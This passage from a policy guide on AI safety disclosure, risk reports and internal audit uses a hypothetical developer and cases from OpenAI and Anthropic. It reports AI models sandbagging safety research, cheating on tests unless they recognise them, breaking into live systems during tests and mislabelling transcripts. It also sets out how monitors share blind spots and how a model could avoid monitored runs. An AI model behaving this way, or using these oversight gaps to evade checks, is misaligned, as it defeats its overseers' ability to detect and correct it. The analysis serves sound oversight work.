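The 40,000 unmonitored runs in the earlier example would break this promise, which allows D about 10,000 a month. Anyone can check whether D published a figure on time and whether that figure met the threshold. Checking whether the figure is accurate requires access to the job list, which an employee, auditor or investigator could have.

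The new sentence still doesn't cover how well the monitor works. D could add that the monitor will catch at least 85 percent of 500 bad transcripts that staff plant each quarter. In the earlier example it caught 430, or 86 percent. With 500 transcripts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the monitor's true detection rate could easily be 84 percent. D should specify that the promise refers to the test score. To estimate the true rate to within one point, D would need to plant about 4,600 transcripts.

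If D promised 100 percent coverage because it sounds better, it would break its framework the first time a server lost a log file. If the new monitor is late, D can change the date in its framework, but it must publish the change with a justification, which readers can judge.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

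A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the group, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

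OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card had clarified it. The company had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked such autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the allegation remains unproven.

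The clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If a company can settle what its framework means in the report on the model in dispute, the framework hardly constrains it. A court might treat such a clarification as a material change to the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify. If OpenAI's reading were wrong, the good-faith exemption might cover its statements about compliance, but it would not cover the missing safeguards.

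The dispute over autonomy is harder for outsiders to resolve because the main evidence is inside OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned of this problem, since the law makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework was specific enough to compare with the system card.

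### Deciding what to withhold

SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

D could sensibly publish its monitor's coverage, the size of the planted test and the detection rate, which readers need to judge its claim, and withhold the kinds of behaviour the monitor tends to miss. The published version could include a notice such as "We have removed two pages on the monitor's blind spots because they would help an attacker." Removing the detection rate because it is embarrassing would be unlawful, since embarrassment is not on the list of permitted reasons.

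SB 53 does not require D to send the unredacted text to any official, however. Unless the Attorney General investigates, nobody outside D will know whether the redactions were necessary. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. Any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken the safeguards.

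The European arrangement is better for checking sensitive claims, while California's is better for letting journalists and researchers find problems that officials miss. A company that sells the same model in both places already has to prepare the full version for Europe. California could ask for a copy at little extra cost to the company, although the state would have to store it securely.

### What investors need

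Investors want to know how AI could affect a company's value, which is a narrower interest than that of the public or a regulator. The non-profit Partnership on AI published its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* in July 2026 to help companies report on AI under existing financial and sustainability standards. None of the main sustainability standards has a section on AI.

The draft relies on the accounting idea of materiality. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. Partnership on AI advises companies to omit everything else, because unnecessary detail hides what is important. It groups the material information under four headings: governance, strategy, the management of risks and opportunities, and metrics and targets. Under these headings, D would report who on the board oversees AI risk, which risks threaten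 its revenue, how it finds and handles them, and which figures it uses to track them.

Suppose D gets a quarter of its revenue, $500 million a year, from Europe. A $1 million fine over the unmonitored runs would be too small to matter to most investors. But they would want to know if the same failure could lead the European Commission to restrict D's model, because that would put the European revenue at risk. Partnership on AI calls this financial materiality and distinguishes it from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. A flaw that endangers strangers but costs D nothing may have only impact materiality. It would then belong in a sustainability report, and an investor who read only the financial accounts would not see it.

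| Information | Public | Regulator | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Safety framework, with redactions | Full framework, under the EU Code | How the board oversees them |
| Test results | Summary in the model report | Methods, results and samples, under the EU Code | Only results that could affect the business |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | General description, with a notice of what D withheld | Full description, under the EU Code | The business risk they create |
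| Possible losses | Whatever D's public accounts contain | On request, if relevant | Likely size and timing |

The versions can differ in detail but should not contradict each other. If D warns investors that its monitoring often fails but describes it as comprehensive in its framework, anyone who accuses D of misleading the public could use the warning as evidence.

### How good the published information is

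The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six companies, and gave companies a chance to respond. The average score was 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

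The average score was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then overstates how much transparency declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores. Without these four, the average would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent.

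The findings on testing matter more for safety than the average score. Companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are the safest. The paper also appeared a month before SB 53 took effect.

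The OECD administers a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a G7 initiative. Participating organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the field and held interviews.

The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming programmes, but few gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. Large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail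 than smaller firms and linked to their own documents instead.

Organisations reported that writing the answers could help a company find gaps in its procedures and settle who was responsible for what, even if nobody outside read them. The claim is plausible, but it comes mainly from organisations that chose to take part, and nobody checked whether their practices improved.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

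Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether compulsory disclosure works. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined policies such as nutrition labels, toxic emissions reports and restaurant hygiene grades. They concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's ordinary decisions. Readers must get information they want when they are making a choice, in a form that lets them compare options, and they must be able to act on it. The company must then notice their response and have the means and a reason to improve.

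Restaurant hygiene grades are simple and popular and seem to meet all these conditions, but they may do less than their supporters believe. Diners can see the grade in the window and eat elsewhere if it is poor, and an owner who loses customers can clean the kitchen. An early study of Los Angeles found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell after the county introduced grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no such benefit. A salmonella outbreak had distorted the original comparison.

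In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider draw on mortgages, medical consent forms and online terms of service to argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. People do not read the documents, cannot understand them if they try, and face far too many of them. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they are easy to enact and offend few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure then takes the place of rules that might have worked.

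SB 53 does not depend on ordinary users of AI reading what developers publish. Few of them are likely to read a system card before using a chatbot, and those who did probably could not judge whether a test of cyberattack skills was sound. Partnership on AI lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as the main audiences for model and system cards. These readers have the time and training to use them. The Midas Project, for example, needed only a few careful readers to make its complaint.

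Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions hold only in part, even for specialists. Comparison fails most clearly, because each developer defines its own thresholds and "High" in one framework need not mean the same as a similar label in another. The ability to act is also limited, because a business customer can change supplier but has little commercial reason to pay more for the safety of strangers. Disclosure about catastrophic risk therefore needs a regulator, a court or an insurer to punish a bad company, which buyers can do when the disclosure is about product quality.

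Companies do respond to the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This does not show that their systems became safer, and companies were less willing to disclose information a year later.

Fung, Graham and Weil also argue that disclosure rules tend to last and improve when some of the companies they cover benefit from them. AI may meet this condition. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further, a month after its own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Such a motive would not make the rules worse, as long as lawmakers, rather than OpenAI, write them.

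Disclosure is likely to change conduct most where a developer has made a specific promise and someone can show that the developer broke it, and least where a company publishes general descriptions that readers cannot compare. Common measures would help, such as a standard way to count monitored runs or to report overlap between training data and tests. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require them.

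## Writing a risk report

In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue how dangerous its systems are at a given date, including systems that only its staff use. D must send the states a summary of any such assessment of its internal model.

The most detailed public examples come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but "not completely negligible", and knew of no complete document of this kind from another frontier developer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the same risk for a newer model. Two weeks later, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covered all its models and more kinds of danger. The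 next edition (August 2026) is 186 pages long.

### Fixing the date and the systems

A risk report should give one date for the systems it describes and another for the evidence it uses. The pilot described the risk in early summer 2025 and drew mostly on evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft. The August 2026 report covers the company's systems as of 15 July. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the company began checking its cybersecurity tests for accidents only on 23 July, yet its findings helped change the August rating. Anthropic was right to use this later evidence, because at least one accident had happened months before, but readers need both dates to see that.

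The most capable system in the August report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was not available to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic reviewed the model before staff used it widely. The review was short and consisted mostly of discussion, and its evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic then allowed limited use in places with better controls. This order is hard to avoid because much of the best evidence about internal use comes from that use itself.

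A risk report can more easily leave out one use of a model than a whole model. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier that should have blocked requests for help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Claude and contractors paid to give feedback. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog yage.ai, says this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Anthropic left these conversations out of the scope of its February report, which it published during this period.

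D should start from the computing records, as with its count of agent runs, and then note which safeguards cover each place where its models run.

### Naming the threats

A threat model describes how harm could come about and who or what would cause it. The August report has three:

- *Misalignment in high-stakes settings.* A model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make later disasters more likely.
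- *Automated research and development.* AI might speed up technology, and especially AI research itself, faster than people can manage.
- *Chemical and biological weapons.* Someone might use a model to help make them.

Anthropic divides misalignment into eight pathways. A model could sabotage safety research or hold back effort on it, plant hidden flaws in code or training data for later models, or copy itself outside the company or run secretly inside it. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments. Ordinary mistakes, such as careless code, do not count.

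Anthropic's report does not treat cyberattacks as a separate threat model. Mowshowitz understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. D needs a heading for cyberattacks in any case, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes those that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

### Ordering the argument as a safety case

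For each threat, the writer needs a claim as testable as a good promise in a safety framework. D could write, "Until 30 June 2027, staff can use the internal model for coding, under the controls listed here, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic cyberattack."

A safety case puts a claim like this at the top and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for a test or a record to support it. D's might have these branches:

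- The model lacks the skill to carry out such an attack. The evidence is its results on hacking tests.
- The model does not tend to attempt one. The evidence is its behaviour in tests and in daily use.
- D's controls would stop an attempt. The evidence is the results of planted attacks.
- D has listed every place where the model runs. The evidence is a comparison with the computing records.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out similar lines of argument for AI. The layout lets a critic attack a particular step instead of the general impression, and it makes the writer decide how the steps fit together. Suppose D is 90 percent sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent. If the conclusion needs all four, D can be only 66 percent sure of it. If instead any one of the first three would be enough to prevent an attack, the argument fails only when all three are false,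 which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

The second figure is usually wrong, because one fact can defeat several arguments at once. A model that could hide its abilities would deliberately do badly on hacking tests, behave well whenever staff were watching, and avoid the controls. If D thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model is like this, the chance that all three arguments fail is at least 5 percent, or 50 times the figure above.

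Once a model passes a certain threshold, Anthropic's policy page (2026) calls for an "affirmative case" that names the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. Bowman and colleagues meant the pilot as practice for this. They titled it a risk report because they were estimating whatever risk existed, and "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. Unlike a safety case, which supports a decision to go ahead, a risk report can conclude that the risk is too high.

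### How the August report argues about misalignment

Anthropic sorts naturally occurring misalignment into three kinds. Some is known, because staff have seen it. Some may be unknown and pervasive, which means that it would appear across a wide range of tasks. The rest may be unknown and depend on a particular context that testing missed. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

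Anthropic fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Invented numbers for D show how the formula behaves.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $1 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.1% | $1 billion | 50% | $500,000 |
| Unknown, in some contexts | 1% | $100 million | 20% | $200,000 |

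More than half of the $800,000 total comes from the kind that D thinks least likely and knows least about. If its true chance is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the total rises to $5.3 million. The safeguards also help least with this kind, which is Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if the company has failed to detect the problem, it has probably failed to deal with it too.

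Most of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. The evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and bad at disguising what they do. If the claim holds, the absence of any sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with covert abilities might recognise that it is being tested.

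Anthropic makes a similar argument for its safeguards. A model that wanted to do serious harm would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, and staff would catch at least one and respond. Suppose D's monitor reads a random quarter of all runs and catches 86 percent of the bad ones it reads. It then has about a 21.5 percent chance of catching any single attempt, but a 91 percent chance of catching at least one of ten. This assumes that the model cannot tell which runs the monitor reads; if it can, and keeps its attempts to the other runs, the monitor will catch none.

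### Why the rating moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

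Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported five days later that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case of its own in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

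Anthropic wrote that the evidence probably still supported "very low", and that it chose "low" mainly because it had become less certain. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a rating. One of the accidents went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The accidents did not show that any model had a hidden plan, but they weakened the case for "very low", because much of that case depended on the company noticing when something went wrong.

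Mowshowitz gives a simpler reason why the overall risk could not have been "very low". Anthropic itself rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone poisoning the training data, as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. D can catch mistakes like this by checking each overall rating against the highest rating among its parts.

### Evidence on capability, and thresholds that move

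The most reassuring evidence about capability is that a model fails at a task it would need to do to cause harm. Developers lose this evidence as models improve. In the August report, Anthropic was less confident about automated research than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a better model cannot score noticeably higher.

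Anthropic had a newer test, CoBench, in which a model tries to find the causes of technical problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. This estimate is useful because readers can compare the next model's score with it, provided that Anthropic does not change the estimate.

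Developers can change the thresholds they use in risk reports. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build one, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold.

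The company said the new wording followed the real danger more closely, and it may be right, since "significantly help" is vague enough that it might describe a good textbook. But a threshold restrains a developer only if it can produce an unwelcome result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied each capability level to safeguards and committed the company to pause if they were not ready. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

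The threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is open to dispute even when its wording doesn't change. Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

After changing a threshold, a developer could protect itself from suspicion by reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds for at least a year. It should also state whether the people who proposed the change had already seen the results.

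### Evidence on behaviour, and models that recognise tests

A model's tendencies are harder to establish than its skills, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in the August report in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model often cheated on a coding test called ImpossibleCode, but it cheated much less when the researchers presented the same test as an evaluation of cheating. It often explained in its reasoning that restraint was the desired behavior in the evaluation. The version without this training cheated about as often under either description.

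A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly change the risk estimate in a report. Suppose D thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its internal model has a dangerous tendency. A test exposes that tendency 90 percent of the time when it is present, and a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the test four times out of five and behave well. The test would then expose the tendency only 18 percent of the time, and a pass would lower D's estimate only to about 8 percent.

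D needs to know how often a *dangerous* model would recognise the test, but it can measure only how often its actual model does. Anthropic argues that recognition only partly undermines its behavioural tests. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them more in exactly the cases where the model was dangerous.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests by the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, but that the two organizations disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized the test. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real surroundings for a test. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 worked out that a step it was considering would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then persuaded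 itself that they were simulated.

Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning is useful as evidence only if training has not taught the model to write what its graders like to see. The yage.ai commentary reports that Anthropic accidentally let its graders see this reasoning in some training runs, affecting 5.1 percent of the material for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. A link between the two is plausible but unproven. A writer who relies on a model's reasoning should report any such exposure beside the evidence.

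### Evidence on safeguards, and how they combine

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, so that whatever gets past one meets another. This claim is weaker if the layers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose D has a filter that blocks dangerous actions and a monitor that stops an agent when it detects one. Each misses 5 percent of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same action is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

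Suppose two safeguards each miss 5 percent of cases, and a fifth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a type of file that neither can read. That cause defeats both safeguards in 1 percent of cases. Each also fails separately in another 4 percent, and these separate failures coincide in about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent, of cases. Together the safeguards miss about 1.16 percent, more than four times the 0.25 percent they would miss if all their failures were independent.

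| | Failures independent | A fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by two safeguards | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| Missed by three safeguards | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| Missed by two, out of 1,000 dangerous actions | 2 or 3 | About 12 |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause still defeats all three 1 percent of the time. D would do better to spend the money on removing the shared cause. If each safeguard then missed 4 percent, two together would miss only 0.16 percent.

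The contractors' conversations show how a single cause can disable two protections. An Anthropic setting meant for internal testing turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the records of which requests the classifier considered dangerous. Both protections, which would have looked separate on a diagram, were off for eleven months. Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations, and staff read 62 that it had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. Even so, the company raised its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low", according to Mowshowitz and to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

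To find out whether its two safeguards share a weakness, D has to run the same planted actions through both and count how many both miss. Separate tests can't show this, because each safeguard will score 95 percent whether they fail together or apart. If they failed independently, both would miss about 2.5 of every 1,000 planted actions on average, so 12 double misses would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The risk report should give this joint figure and list what the safeguards have in common: the underlying model, the logging system, the settings and the people who maintain them.

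Anthropic's two main monitors for internal use are both Claude models, so they may share blind spots with each other and with the models they monitor. One checks a random quarter of certain agent runs. A further filter removes most false alarms, and staff read about 50 suspicious runs a week. In some tests, the filter also removed more than half of the genuine cases.

All of these calculations treat failures as accidents. A model that wanted to avoid the safeguards could look for actions that both of them miss, and then 1.16 percent would be far too optimistic. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that the monitoring can be switched off in simple ways. When researchers asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these, which is reassuring if the models answered as well as they could.

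### Evidence produced by AI models

AI models now help to write the tests, read the transcripts and judge the results that a risk report depends on. They are used partly because of the volume of material, since nobody at Anthropic could read 481 million transcripts. But the model that produces the evidence may be the one being assessed, or one closely related to it.

Anthropic has seen a model hold back effort on a task without telling anyone. According to the yage.ai commentary, the company asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent accepted that the research was legitimate but was uneasy about its purpose. It decided to do only minor work on existing methods and recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook.

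Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores looked normal, and staff did not open the notebook for three days. When they did, they could at least read the reason, because the agents had recorded it there.

The same behaviour at D could distort its risk report. Suppose a model could have found 16 weaknesses in D's monitor but held back and found only 10. D would repair those and truthfully report that it had fixed every known weakness, even though six others remained.

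A model can also distort evidence by mislabelling it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that agents in simulations sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Such simulations show what models can do under pressure, but not how often they do it in actual use.

D can routinely check whether the model is withholding effort or applying false labels. It can give the model equivalent tasks with and without a safety purpose, mix in flaws that staff already know about, and have people examine a random sample of what the model called harmless. Using a model from another developer would give some protection against shared blind spots, though models trained on similar data may still share them. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude raised at least one sensible concern, that the company's models might have adapted to its tests,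 but the review cannot count as independent support for the conclusion.

### Stating the remaining risk

Anthropic describes its reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it states its main conclusions in words that have no agreed scale. Anthropic and Mowshowitz looked at the same evidence, and Anthropic chose "low" and thought "very low" defensible, while Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". Nobody can tell whether they disagree about the danger or about what the words mean.

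The meaning of "low" can determine how much D ought to spend. If it means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If it means 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million a year. On these grounds alone, monitoring that costs $5 million a year and prevents most of the expected loss is worth buying only in the second case.

A reasonable objection to numbers is that nobody has data on catastrophes that have never happened, so a figure such as 0.3 percent suggests false precision. A wide range avoids most of this problem. If D's experts put the chance between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, the report can give that range and explain the disagreement. D can also define its words and keep the definitions from one report to the next, for example by using "low" only for chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year.

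The last part of the report sets out what would change the conclusion. Anthropic lists several ways in which it could be wrong, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that behaviour may change suddenly as models grow. These are honest limitations, but no particular event would oblige the company to revise its rating. D could be more specific:

> As of 31 January 2027, using evidence up to 20 February, we estimate that the chance of our internal model carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack over the next year is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. We will reassess within two weeks if both safeguards miss more than 5 of 1,000 planted actions, if we find any place where the model runs without a monitor, or if the model's results on matched safety and capability tasks differ by more than 3 percentage points.

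If D's safeguards share a cause of failure as in the example above, about 12 of the planted actions will get past both, and D will have to reassess. Staff can check the conditions every month without waiting for the next report, as long as D decides in advance who receives the results and who can stop the model.

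## Reporting risk inside the company and to the regulator

The person who first notices a danger in an AI system often has no power to stop it. Suppose in February 2027 an engineer at D runs 1,000 planted actions through the filter and the monitor, and 12 of them get past both safeguards. D promised in its risk report to carry out a reassessment if more than 5 did. The engineer can start repairing the monitor, but only senior managers can stop staff from using the internal model or postpone next week's release.

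An engineer's warning has to pass through people who have reasons to hold it back. The engineer's manager may want to fix the fault before anyone hears of it, and the head of engineering may have promised a release date. If warnings pass through three managers and each passes on four out of five serious ones, only about half reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A second route that works equally well and fails for unrelated reasons would raise the share to about 76 percent.

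### Who is responsible for a risk

Banks and other large companies commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Operating teams build and run the systems and are accountable for the resulting risks. A risk function sets limits and challenges the operating teams' judgments. Internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board.

At D, the head of monitoring is responsible for the 12 missed actions and has to fix the cause. The chief risk officer asks whether the explanation is convincing and can insist on a second test. Some months later, internal audit checks whether the fix worked and whether the warning reached the right people in time.

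D's safety team built the monitor, so for this purpose it is an operating team, even if its members worry about safety more than anyone else at D. Someone else has to judge whether the monitor is good enough. The risk officer's staff should not redesign the monitor themselves, or they will later be judging their own work.

D also has to decide who can stop its internal model. It could let the engineer on duty suspend the model for 48 hours, and require the chief risk officer and the head of research to agree before it runs again. An unnecessary pause would slow D's work for two days. If a pause required several managers to sign off, the model would keep running while they tried to reach each other.

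### Setting up internal audit

Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks, but AI developers have mostly relied on outside tests of particular models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' wider organisation and controls. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body, but they can decide who does the checking.

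Auditors can examine a company at three levels. A model-level audit checks whether tests of dangerous abilities are sound and whether filters block what they should. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and its findings go out of date fastest. A system-level audit covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and what information they have. It is the cheapest and its findings last longest, but a company can have excellent written procedures and still have controls that fail.

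D's 40,000 unmonitored runs show why the choice of audit level matters. Governance auditors would find a policy that requires monitoring, and model auditors might confirm that the monitor detects 86 percent of bad transcripts. Only system-level auditors would compare the monitor's logs with the computing records and find the unmonitored runs.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the work.

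- *In-house auditors* know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may think that D is marking its own homework.
- *An outside firm* can start quickly and looks more independent. However, D would have to share more sensitive information with it, and the firm may also want to sell D consulting services.
- *A mixed team* has an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. It takes more coordination, but the paper finds that it offers the best balance.

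A company can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024. D should probably start with a mixed team, since few people understand both auditing and AI. If it hires auditors from its own safety team, they should not audit controls they recently helped to design.

The value of an audit depends largely on what auditors can access. Auditors who see only policies and system documents can judge whether a control is well designed, but they need interviews, incident records and often technical evidence such as logs to find out whether it works. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

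Model weights are the most sensitive technical evidence, but auditors don't need them to count unmonitored runs. For more sensitive questions, D could let auditors work in a secure room or give them access for a limited time. OpenAI similarly gave the evaluation group Apollo Research restricted access to two models' written reasoning. If D still refuses access to something important, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

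Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for a developer whose systems change every month. Auditing everything quarterly would take too much time from the engineers who answer the auditors' questions. D could automate the monthly comparison of job lists and logs, audit its governance once a year, and keep some staff free for urgent reviews, which typically take six to eight weeks.

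Internal audit should report to D's board. The board should appoint the head of audit, approve the audit plan and set the budget, because a chief executive who controls the budget can discourage unwelcome findings without forbidding any. Each finding also needs an owner and a deadline. In a sample finding from the paper, the company had deleted the records of an incident before anyone could investigate it. The auditors recommend keeping such records for longer, and a named manager has to make the change by a set date.

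The data breach at the credit agency Equifax shows why audit findings need follow-up. In 2017, attackers stole the data of more than 140 million people through a software flaw that the company had known about but not repaired. According to a 2019 US Senate report, an internal audit two years earlier had found a backlog of more than 8,500 unrepaired flaws. Equifax left several of the audit's findings unresolved and did not repeat the audit.

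Unlike most outside evaluators, internal auditors are there all year, can examine models that the public never sees, and can check whether a repair lasted. But their approval carries less weight with outsiders. Anthropic had an internal team and the outside evaluator METR each review its pilot sabotage report. The case for internal audit at AI developers still rests mainly on experience in other industries, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that developers may need arrangements that no other industry has tried.

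### What the board needs

A board that meets a few times a year can't supervise AI risk by reading a 186-page report. It needs a few figures, a threshold for each, the name of the person responsible, and a rule for what happens when D crosses the threshold. D could start with these three:

| Indicator | February 2027 | Threshold | Person responsible | If D crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
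| Internal agent runs that the monitor scored within 24 hours | 99.6% | Below 99.9% | Head of infrastructure | No new agent projects start until coverage recovers |
| Planted actions that both safeguards missed, out of 1,000 a month | 12 | More than 5 | Head of monitoring | The internal model loses write access to D's code within 24 hours, and D reassesses the risk within two weeks |
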